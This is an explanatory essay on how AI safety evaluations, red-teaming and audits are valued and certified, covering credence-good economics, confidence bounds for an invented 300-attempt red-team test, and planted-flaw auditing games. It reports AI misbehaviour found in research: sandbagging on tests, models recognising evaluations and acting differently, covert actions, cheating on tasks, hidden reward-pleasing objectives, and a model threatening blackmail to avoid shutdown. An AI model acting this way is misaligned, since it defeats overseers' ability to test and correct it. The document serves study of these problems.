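# How to value and certify AI safety evaluations, red-teaming and audits

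## What it means to value and certify safety work

AI safety assessment examines what an advanced AI model can do, how it tends to behave, whether its safeguards hold, and whether the developer (the company that trains and releases the model) takes the precautions it describes. Developers do much of this work themselves and leave some of it to outside assessors. Valuing safety work means estimating what it is worth. Certifying means formally stating, after an independent check, that a developer met a defined standard or that a defined claim held at a given time.

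Safety work is hard to value and certify because most people who depend on the results never see how the assessors reached them. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, wrote that consumers, businesses and governments have to trust what AI companies report about their own tests. Eight months later, the evaluators who spoke to NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) still knew of no common rules on how they should work with developers or what their reports should contain. The value of a successful test is also hard to measure, because nobody can count the harms it led a developer to prevent.

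### The terms

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A developer worried that its new model knows too much about dangerous viruses might ask it a fixed set of virology questions and score the answers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tests of a model's outputs from tests of what people can do with the model. The second kind includes uplift studies, which compare how well testers do a task with and without access to the model. Both kinds measure a proxy. Testers can't carry out a biological attack to learn whether a model would help with one, so they might measure whether it shortens the time needed to plan an imaginary attack.

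Red-teaming means trying to make a model or its safeguards fail in order to find weaknesses. For example, a developer that has trained its model to refuse questions about nerve agents might ask specialists to try to get it to answer them. CSET cautions that people in the field use the term in several senses, so two developers that both report "red-teaming" may have done quite different things.

An audit examines a developer's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. Suppose a developer promises that only forty employees can reach the files containing its trained model. An auditor would read the access logs, interview the security staff and report whether the promise holds. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, requires the standard to be set before the audit starts, since otherwise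 the auditor cannot know which information is relevant. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use a stricter definition, under which auditors verify the developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its practices, with deep access to confidential material for both. They wrote in January 2026 that auditing of the most capable AI systems did not yet exist by that definition. They also use "evaluation" more widely than most testers do, to cover any measurement or analysis of a model, a system or an organisation.

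A certificate is the formal statement that may follow. The auditor of the forty-employee promise might sign a page declaring that on 1 March the developer's access controls met a named security standard. *What is certification?* (2021), published by IAF, the former international association of accreditation bodies, gives ISO's definition of certification as "third-party attestation". The ISO text on attestation, reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, adds that such a statement conveys assurance but does not by itself provide a legal guarantee.

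Accreditation is approval of an assessor by a body that checks the assessor's competence and independence. Before hiring an auditor, the developer might check whether the firm is accredited for security audits. According to ISO/IEC, an accreditation body's authority can come from a government, contracts or merely market acceptance. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with tiers and specialties.

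An appraisal is an estimate of what a piece of safety work is worth, in money or another stated unit. A safety team defending its budget might estimate how much expected damage last year's tests prevented for each dollar spent.

Outside research organisations, most of them non-profits, do much of the specialist testing. They include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research, Transluce, and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. Among commercial firms, the security company Irregular has evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 for hacking ability, and the consultancy Accenture agreed in September 2026 to place assessors inside Anthropic with employee-like access. Governments have their own institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which both test models before release.

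ISO/IEC reserves the term "third party" for an assessor who is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. If an external consultant acts on a company's behalf and under its control, the work is first-party, just as it would be if employees had done it. Much of what developers describe as external testing could be first-party or third-party, depending on who chose the methods and who could veto the report.

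### One test and three questions

Suppose that a developer, shortly before releasing a model, pays an outside team $400,000 to make 300 attempts to break the model's safeguards, and none of the attempts succeeds. This example and its figures are invented. Later calculations will use the same figures where needed.

Records can largely settle whether the team did the work. The team has transcripts of its attempts, the developer has server logs of the same sessions, and an outsider who obtains both can compare them and count the attempts. ISO/IEC calls this verification, which means confirming claims about past events or results already obtained. In practice, outsiders can rarely make this comparison. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, sometimes mention outside evaluators only in general terms, omit their methods, or do not name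 them.

A complete log of 300 attempts does not show whether the team did the work well, because the attempts might be 300 different ideas from experienced attackers or one idea reworded 300 times. Results depend heavily on who does the testing. CSET describes an uplift study of biological attack planning in which the participants' own expertise mattered more to their success than access to a language model did. Results also depend on working conditions. SecureBio disclosed, as NPR reported, that OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with the model Astra before release but that it received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. SecureBio cut the scope of its work to fit. The short access and reduced scope are reasons to have less confidence in the result, but they do not show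 what a longer test would have found.

The results of even excellent safety work may not mean much outside the test settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that they do. Some models also recognise tests and may behave better during them. Mallen still thinks evaluations have produced fairly strong evidence that when current systems game a task, they are not doing so for a long-term goal beyond it. Judging the quality of safety work therefore takes a second expert who knows what a competent team would have tried and how far the findings apply.

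The counterfactual value of a safety test is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. If the developer would have released the same model on the same day with the same safeguards, even a flawless test changed nothing about the release. If the company's board would otherwise have delayed the launch by a month, the test was worth something to the company, and perhaps nothing to the public. A test may also have an effect before it takes place. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who expect an outside review may invest earlier in stronger protections, so 300 failed attempts to break the model could be a sign of improvements made because the test was booked. Even an expert can't inspect this difference directly, because there is no record of the release that would have taken place without the test.

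The benefit of a test is easier to trace when it finds a problem. The British and American institutes have found safety issues before release that developers then fixed. But we could credit the institutes with the whole benefit only if we knew that the developers would not soon have found the same faults themselves.

### Why a clean result is a credence good

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can learn their quality. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which the buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, which the buyer has to use first. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after using them.

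In the standard example, car repair, the driver can see that the car runs again but cannot tell whether it needed the new part. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) restates the two premises of Darby and Karni's 1973 argument, that the seller knows more than the customer about what the customer needs and that it is cheaper to get the diagnosis and the repair from the same seller. Darby and Karni concluded that even competing sellers would persistently prescribe more than necessary. Consistent with this, a later Swiss study found that an average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family, who can judge the advice for themselves.

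Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three ways a customer can lose. Undertreatment is a cheap fix for a serious fault, overtreatment is an expensive fix for a trivial one, and overcharging is a bill for work the seller did not do. The counterparts in safety testing are a shallow test of a dangerous model, an exhaustive test of a harmless one, and an invoice for 300 attempts when the team made far fewer.

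They also show that a market can keep experts honest, provided that customers are alike, taking a diagnosis to a second expert costs too much, and customers can either verify which service the expert performed or rely on a liability rule against inadequate work. In Chiu and Karni's model, customers differ in how much it burdens them to wait or seek a second opinion, and no equilibrium is free of fraud. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions, but buyers of AI safety tests look more like Chiu and Karni's customers, since a large developer with its own red team can check an assessor's work far more cheaply than a small insurer can.

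The clean result in the invented case is harder to judge than a car repair, because a driver at least learns whether the car starts. The developer learns that 300 attempts failed, which could happen with a skilled team testing sound safeguards or a careless team testing weak ones. If a member of the public breaks the safeguards a week after release, the developer discovers that the team missed something. Months without a reported break show much less, because perhaps nobody tried, or somebody succeeded and kept it secret. Liability therefore gives little protection until harm has occurred and someone has traced it to the missed weakness. The developer can verify how many attempts the team made, but can hardly verify how good they were. Dulleck and Kerschbamer leave out of their model cases where experts differ in ability or where the customer cannot observe the effort put into a diagnosis,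 because they consider these problems less specific to credence goods. These are the main problems in safety testing, since the diagnosis is all that the buyer gets.

When an attack succeeds, the red team can hand over the exact wording that defeated the safeguards, and the developer can try it the same afternoon, so the buyer can confirm the finding directly. If the team reports no successful attacks, the buyer has to take that result largely on trust.

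Unlike a driver, who wants a working car and has no use for a false diagnosis from a mechanic, a developer with a launch date may be content with a clean report, deserved or not. The assessor also has reasons to keep the developer content. METR disclosed that its need for access to unreleased models and free computing power encourages "a cordial relationship" with AI companies, from which it says it otherwise takes no payment. When both the developer and the assessor prefer good news, people who read the report later are at risk of being misled.

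The reader of a safety evaluation can pay someone to check it, but cheaper checking does not always leave the customer better off. *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which an expert sets prices and gives advice, and the customer may then pay to verify the advice. The customer gains nothing if verification is prohibitively expensive, and also gains nothing if it is free, because the expert then captures the whole benefit of the trade. At some costs in between, the customer does gain, and Kim describes the outcome as mutually beneficial. The model concerns a single customer buying treatment, so it applies only loosely to a market in which many outsiders rely on one test.

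### Who needs an answer, and for what

People who ask what a safety test was worth are making different decisions, so a good answer for one can be useless to another.

| Who asks | The decision | What the answer must establish |
|---|---|---|
| A developer buying tests | Release the model, fix it or delay it | Whether the team would have found a serious weakness if there was one |
| A funder of safety work | Which organisation or project to support next | What happened because of the money |
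| An insurer | Whether to offer cover, and at what premium | Whether developers that pass such tests suffer smaller losses |
| A regulator | Whether to accept a developer's account or intervene | Whether the work took place and met the required standard |
| A court | Whether the developer took reasonable care | What the developer knew and did at the time |
| Anyone checking a pledge to spend on safety | Whether to give the developer credit for the spending | Whether the money bought work that would not otherwise have happened |

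Insurers may have the strongest commercial motive to want independent audits. Some exclude AI-related harm from their policies because the risks are new, possibly catastrophic and poorly measured, according to Miles Brundage and colleagues. Careful developers are also at a disadvantage without trustworthy information, because they pay for real precautions while careless rivals make the same claims and spend less. Brundage, who founded the non-profit AVERI to promote independent audits, told Kahn that insurers, investors and large business customers might each come to demand them. AVERI's donors include the AI Underwriting Company, a specialised AI insurer that writes standards such audits would check, so Brundage has an interest in being optimistic about insurance.

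NPR reported in September 2026 that no law required developers to submit to third-party evaluation, and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. That same week, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary White House document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Someone will have to judge whether they have kept that promise. The last row of the table applies to promises of money and depends on additionality, which means that the work would not have been done, or not as well, without the payment or credit. A developer that relabels its existing testing budget as a safety pledge funds no additional work.

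A court needs evidence of whether a developer or its customer took reasonable care before the outcome was known. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help provide it. The $400,000 test could therefore be valuable evidence in court even if it had no effect on the release. A funder who saw that it had no effect would have good reason to spend the next $400,000 elsewhere.

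## Writing a checkable claim and weighing the test evidence

The developer in the invented case might publish this result: "We red-teamed the model extensively before release and found no serious weaknesses." An insurer or a regulator can do little with that claim, because almost nothing could show it to be false. If somebody later got dangerous instructions out of the model, the developer could answer that the released version differed from the tested one, that the attacker had more time than the testers, or that the weakness was not serious.

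### Rewriting the claim

A checkable version names the model, the threat, the attackers, the measure of success, the dates and the evidence that would count against it:

> From 2 to 20 March 2026, ten people attacked build 4.2.1 of the model through its public interface, with the same safeguards customers will have. Four break AI safeguards for a living and six have chemistry degrees. Each made 30 attempts, of up to two hours each, to get instructions for making any of five nerve agents named in advance. We counted an attempt as a success if either of two outside chemists, using a scoring guide written before testing began, judged that the answer would give a chemistry graduate substantial help. None of the 300 attempts succeeded. We infer that fewer than one in a hundred attempts of this kind would succeed against this build. A successful attempt left out of our count would refute the result,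 and four successes in another hundred attempts of this kind would be strong evidence against the inference.

The build number matters because a developer trains and uses many versions of a model before releasing one. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo argues that such testing could not have caught problems like the one behind the July 2026 attack on the software platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator. Still, a test of build 4.2.1 in March is weak evidence about the build the developer's employees were using in January.

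The attackers' skill and time limit which threats the claim covers. Ten people with two hours per attempt might resemble a determined amateur or a small criminal group, but they don't resemble a state laboratory that can spend a year on the problem. The claim therefore doesn't cover threats from states.

The testers have to fix the success criterion in advance, since otherwise they could change it after reading a worrying answer so that the answer doesn't count. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats test suites, thresholds and grading logic as part of a system's compliance evidence, which auditors must be able to inspect. In the invented case, an auditor should therefore see the chemists' scoring guide and the answers they rejected, as well as the final count of zero.

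The last sentence of the claim separates what was recorded from what was inferred. One later success would prove that a working attack exists, but it would not refute an inferred rate of under 1%. Four successes in 100 later attempts would be hard to reconcile with that rate, because a true rate of 1% would produce four or more less than 2% of the time.

### What 300 failures support

The "one in a hundred" comes from a short calculation. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If *p* is the same for every attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a completely clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

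(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05

1 − *p* = 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.9901

*p* ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

The bound after *n* clean attempts is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* for small *p*, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. Here it gives 3/300, which is again 1%.

The 95% describes the test method, which would give a clean result less than one time in twenty if the true rate were above 1%. The probability that the true rate is below 1% also depends on what the reader believed beforehand, so it may not be 95%. Someone who began by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely would put it close to 95%. Someone who knew that attackers had broken every comparable model within a week should put it lower.

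Even a correct bound of 1% may not be reassuring. At that rate, a person who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean attempts, which would cost $4 million at the price of the invented test. The bound also depends on the graders' accuracy. If the two chemists recognised only 80% of the answers that would help, the bound would rise from 1% to about 1.2%.

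Repeated ideas weaken the evidence far more. Suppose each of the ten people had one idea and reworded it thirty times. Once an idea has failed, its rewordings will probably fail too, so the test provides closer to ten pieces of information than 300. The bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. (The rule of three gives 30% because it is less accurate for small samples.) The same $400,000 test, with zero successes, is therefore compatible with a model against which one new idea in four would succeed.

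Most teams would fall somewhere in between. Survey statisticians handle similar cases with an effective sample size, *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *m* is the number of attempts per person and ρ measures how closely one person's attempts resemble each other, from 0 for unrelated attempts to 1 for copies. With *n* = 300 and *m* = 30, the approximate results are:

| Resemblance (ρ) | Effective attempts | 95% upper bound |
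|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Nobody can estimate ρ from 300 failures, because the outcomes are all the same. Somebody has to read the transcripts and count the distinct ideas. If a developer publishes this count with the number of attempts, outsiders can work out a rough bound.

Even 300 unrelated ideas would only be the ideas that occurred to these ten people. *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, by Chowdhury and Kumar, recommends red-teaming to start finding out where a system fails, and benchmarks later, when it is clear what needs measuring. A red team looks wherever it expects a weakness, so its attempts are not a random sample of the attacks the model will face. The bound is too pessimistic if the team is better than the real attackers, and it may be far too optimistic if one real attacker thinks of something that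 none of the ten did.

### What a clean result takes for granted

The arithmetic accounts only for chance. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the other assumptions behind a safety argument that rests on tests. Evaluators usually work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks, try to get the model to do them, and trigger a precaution, such as withholding the model, if the model succeeds. If it fails, developers infer that it is probably not dangerous. For an existing model, this inference requires assuming that the evaluators considered every relevant threat, that the proxy tasks are valid, and that the evaluators drew out the model's full ability.

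Barnett and Thiergart are writing about tests of dangerous abilities, where the result is reassuring if the model fails. In the invented test, the attackers' failure is the reassuring result. The same assumptions apply, but the team must also have drawn out the best attacks.

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify the assumption about threats for deliberate misuse, provided they can find every route to harm that malicious people could find. They are much less hopeful about AI systems that act on their own, which may find routes that no human has thought of. The invented claim covers five nerve agents and one interface, so a reader can see that it leaves out other poisons and a stolen copy of the model, which was not clear from the vague version.

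A proxy task is valid only if a model that fails it could not succeed at the real task. If there is a second route to the same harm that the evaluators did not expect, failing the proxy no longer rules out that harm. In the hypothetical case, the chemists' judgment of a written answer is a proxy for someone actually making a nerve agent, but a determined person might learn more from several harmless-looking answers than the chemists saw in any one of them.

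Evaluators can also miss what a model can do because they use poor prompts, lack the right tools or run out of time. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators more access than the public gets, such as a version without safety training and permission to train it further. If evaluators with that access can't get help with a nerve agent, ordinary customers probably can't either. A claim should therefore state what access the evaluators had. For harm that a model might cause on its own, evaluators would have to get close to the limit of what the model can do, and Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to show that they have.

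A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report raises the possibility that a model could do this on tests of dangerous abilities, either on people's instructions or by its own choice. A misaligned model might do it to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

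Short, controlled tests can miss failures that occur in long, messy use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some employees a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. The model failed in ways that the pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and then restored limited access. A set of tests can be improved in this way, but until the pause, a clean result on the old set would have been misleading.

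Barnett and Thiergart want regulation that makes developers publish and justify their assumptions, has outside experts review the justifications, and stops development where a justification is inadequate. They also argue that nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions for autonomous systems. A strict regulator would therefore have to halt the most advanced work immediately, however good the tests were. Whether that is acceptable depends on how likely and how bad the harm is. Publishing the assumptions is worthwhile either way and takes little effort. They also think developers should run evaluations even when the assumptions fail, as long as nobody presents the results as proof of safety.

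Using today's results to predict the next model requires seven more assumptions on their list. One, which they consider impossible to justify at present, is that warning signs appear far enough ahead of the dangerous ability for evaluators to catch them. This is a good reason to test the successor to build 4.2.1 rather than rely on a claim about build 4.2.1.

### Models that recognise tests

When a model recognises a test, the result can overstate or understate how safe the model is. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave well because it believes it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

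To measure whether models can tell tests from real use, researchers show them transcripts of both and ask which is which. They usually report AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts and nine leading models. The best score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for transcripts of a model using tools to work through a task. In 2026, Li and colleagues tested twelve models on 746 transcripts and found scores from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so their best scores, 0.83 and 0.89, don't establish a trend.

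Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on how well models recognize tests unprompted, since a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. That holds only if the models answer honestly, which the researchers did not test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) avoids relying on models' answers by examining the internal activity of six openly available models. A simple classifier trained on this activity separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six.

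Models also mention evaluation without being prompted. Apollo found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of its runs in one set of tests, and Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that six models mentioned in their reasoning that they were under evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Li and colleagues warn that counting such remarks gives only a minimum for how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise a test and not mention it.

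The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo trained two models to avoid covert actions, such as lying or withholding information. The rate of these actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions increased when the researchers removed test recognition from a model's reasoning and decreased when they inserted it. Some of the improvement may therefore have been limited to tests, and OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) acknowledges that models' growing awareness of being tested may confound the results.

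A smaller experiment points to the same conclusion. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

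Hsu and Arnesen found the opposite. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain part of this gap. When a model guessed correctly that the test concerned respect for warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the aim was to resist malicious instructions hidden in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it mistook a genuine warning for a trick. The test and real cases were only approximately matched, and the study covered only six models. According to the survey of research in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that models' statements about being under test have little effect on what they do.

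No single correction can turn a test score into a real-world rate if the effect varies this much between models and tests. Developers would have to measure the effect for each model, and they do not always publish it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, cheema (2026) cites a score under which recognition of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The card gives little or no estimate of how much better or worse the model behaved as a result. Readers therefore have a reason to distrust the audit but cannot correct its results for this effect.

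Suppose the transcripts from the invented test show the model suspecting a test in 240 of the 300 attempts. A cautious reader could make a rough adjustment by counting only the other 60, which raises the bound from 1% to about 5%, even if every attempt used a different idea. The true figure could still be higher, since the transcripts may not show every suspicion. Assessors can also decline to give an opinion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* records that one outside evaluator refused to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

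The obvious remedy is a more realistic test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes taking real conversations, removing identifying details and letting a new model continue from the same point, while another model simulates the responses of its tools. Inconsistencies in those responses can still reveal that the conversation is a test, and newer models may recognize a test setting that earlier models did not. But OpenAI also found that models with better scores in the test of warnings tended to do better in real use. A test that misjudges every model's failure rate can still help a buyer choose between two models, so its results support "safer than the previous version" better than "fails less than 1% of the time".

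### Whether a safety score measures safety

Developers often support their claims with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. A high score is little evidence of safety if the benchmark measures something else. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) compared the safety scores of dozens of models with their general capability, measured by ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. Many of the safety scores rose with capability and with the amount of computing used in training. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its general improvement as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues propose that researchers check for this correlation and prefer safety measures that do not simply rise with capability.

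A safety benchmark can still be meaningful when its scores correlate strongly with capability, because a more capable model may misunderstand fewer instructions and so cause fewer accidents. But a better score cannot show that the developer's safety work produced the improvement, which is what a funder of that work wants to know. It would be fairer to compare the model with others of similar capability than with the developer's last release.

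*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found other weaknesses. Most of the benchmarks (170) tested only for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of attacks, and just two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. For 166, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguished more serious harms from less serious ones, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the distinction. Most reported a single figure with no margin of error, so a reader would have to look up the sample size to do even the simple calculation used for the 300 attempts.

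Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers state which risks they leave out, search more openly for new failures, justify their severity scales and write "observed frequency" instead of "probability". They also want designers to combine failure rates with estimates of how often the dangerous situation arises in practice. Two chatbots with the same failure rate can cause different amounts of harm. Suppose each fails 1% of the time when asked for dangerous help, but one receives such a request in one of every 1,000 conversations and the other in one of every 10,000. Over a million conversations each, the first will fail about ten times and the second about once.

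These changes would connect scores more closely to harm, but they would not by themselves separate safety from capability. A benchmark claim would still need the comparison that Ren and colleagues made.

### Whether evaluations are rigorous enough to use

Some critics object more fundamentally to how researchers design and interpret evaluations. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute criticised tests for "scheming", in which researchers put a model in an invented situation to see whether it will secretly act against its developers' wishes. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports the institute's complaints that many of these tests rely on anecdotes, lack hypotheses and control conditions, have weak theoretical motivation and attract exaggerated interpretations. The institute compared them to 1970s studies in which researchers, excited by the prospect of talking to apes,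 read too much into stories of chimpanzees using sign language.

In one of the best-known examples, Anthropic gave models access to the emails of a fictional employee who was having an affair and planned to shut them down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Much of the press coverage left out that the researchers had repeatedly tried to produce blackmail. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, explained that whenever a model found a harmless alternative, such as emailing the chief executive, the team removed it, in that case by writing that the chief executive was on a plane.

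Lynch and others reply that such experiments are meant to find out what a model will do under particular conditions, and that the most alarming examples help identify real dangers. If a single case proves that something can happen, a control group adds nothing to that proof. This reply is sound, but it defends only positive findings. No single case can prove a clean result, so clean results most need the rigour the institute asked for.

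The best answer to the wider criticism is that decision-makers will act with or without evaluations. Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that imperfect results are far better than policy made without evidence, provided that readers know exactly who the evaluators were, what they did, how they did it and what they found. Many companies publish too little for readers to know this. Conrad Stosz of Transluce made a similar point to NPR, calling evaluation results among the industry's best evidence on the safety of its models. These arguments justify using weak evidence if it is treated as weak, but they give a regulator no reason to accept "we found no serious weaknesses" as a finding.

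The institute's demand for controls also suggests an inexpensive improvement to the invented test. The developer could give the same ten people a second model with a weakness it knows about, without telling them which model is which. If they miss that weakness too, their 300 failures against the first model are very weak evidence about it.

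## Measuring how well assessors find problems

We don't know how many weaknesses a real model has, so we can't calculate what share of them a red team found. But a developer can plant a known number of weaknesses in a model and count how many the assessors find. This gives an estimate of their detection rate, the share of real problems of that kind that they would find, even though the real model's safety remains uncertain.

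### Running a planted-flaw test

The developer in the invented case could make twenty copies of build 4.2.1, plant one flaw in each of ten copies and leave the other ten sound. One copy's safeguards might stop working after a very long conversation, and another's might work in English but fail in Welsh. The flaws should be ones that could arise in ordinary development, and some should be hard to find, because a team that finds ten obvious flaws has shown little. Someone also has to confirm that each flaw exists. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, in which assessors looked for models that hid some of their ability. A model counted as flawed only if it scored at least ten percentage points higher on some task when the input contained a secret password.

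The assessors mustn't know which copies are flawed, or how many. Ideally they wouldn't know the job is a trial either, because people tend to work harder when they know someone is checking them. An outside referee should choose the flaws and keep the answers, since a developer that wants its assessor to look good could pick easy flaws or leak the answers.

The copies without planted flaws are included to measure false alarms. A team that reported a flaw in every copy would find all ten planted flaws, but its reports would be worthless. False alarms are a minor problem when testing safeguards, because the developer can try a reported attack for itself. They are more serious when testing for hidden tendencies such as deliberate underperformance, which are much harder to confirm.

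The referee has to decide in advance what counts as finding a flaw, because the scoring rule affects the detection rate. To win the UK test outright, the assessors had to be at least 90% confident that each underperforming model was underperforming, no more than 50% confident that any sound model was, and able to give legible evidence for each accusation. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is more lenient, allowing ten guesses about what is wrong with a model and counting a success if any of them is right.

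A reliable figure takes many trials, and full tests of all twenty copies, at $400,000 each, would cost $8 million. Shorter trials would be cheaper, but they would measure only what the team can do in that time. The referee could instead plant all ten flaws in one copy, but then finding one flaw might lead the team to the next, and there would be no sound copy to test for false alarms. Several buyers could share one set of copies if nobody leaks the answers.

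### From a detection rate to the chance of a flaw

Suppose the outside team finds six of the ten planted flaws. Its estimated detection rate is 60%, but because the sample is small, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%. A team with a true rate of 26% would find six or more flaws only about 2.5% of the time, and a team with a true rate of 88% would find six or fewer about as often. Even if the team found all ten, the lower limit would be about 69%.

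The detection rate shows how much a clean report should reassure a reader. Suppose that before the test, the chance of a serious flaw in the real model was 10%. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have a serious flaw, and the team would miss 40 of those. If it raised no false alarms, it would also give clean reports to the 900 sound models. That makes 940 clean reports, of which 40 are wrong, or 4.3%. With *p* for the prior chance of a flaw and *d* for the detection rate, the formula is:

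chance of a flaw after a clean report = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

| Detection rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 26% | 7.6% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 88% | 1.3% |

The clean report lowers the estimated risk at every point in the interval, but the remaining risk could be nearly six times higher at one end than at the other. If the team had found 60 of 100 planted flaws, the interval would narrow to about 50–70%, and the remaining risk would be 5.3% at the low end and 3.3% at the high end.

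False alarms make both clean reports and reports of flaws less reliable. If the team also wrongly reported flaws in two of the ten sound copies, we would expect it to clear only 720 of the 900 sound models. It would also clear the 40 flawed models it missed, so 5.3% of its 760 clean reports would be wrong. It would report flaws in 60 flawed models and 180 sound ones, so an unconfirmed report of a flaw would be correct only a quarter of the time.

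The assumed 10% chance of a serious flaw matters as much as the detection rate and is harder to justify. A reader who started at 50% instead would still put the chance at 29% after a clean report from this team.

### Auditing games

An auditing game is a planted-flaw test in which one team prepares the model and another investigates it without knowing what is wrong. In the best-known example, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model the hidden aim of pleasing the reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. They did this partly by training the model on documents, and then trained it to conceal the aim. Four teams of people investigated, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three discovered the aim.

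Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped the successful teams. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) mentions sparse autoencoders, which break that activity down into features that a person can often interpret. When Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game, such tools and a search of the training data were most important to winning. Because all four teams looked for the same flaw, three successes out of four show roughly how hard that flaw was to find, but they don't establish any one team's detection rate.

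People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. Expert auditors are also scarce and vary in skill. AI agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agents, which may have inflated both figures. Another of its agents found seven of ten behaviours planted in other models, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to review.

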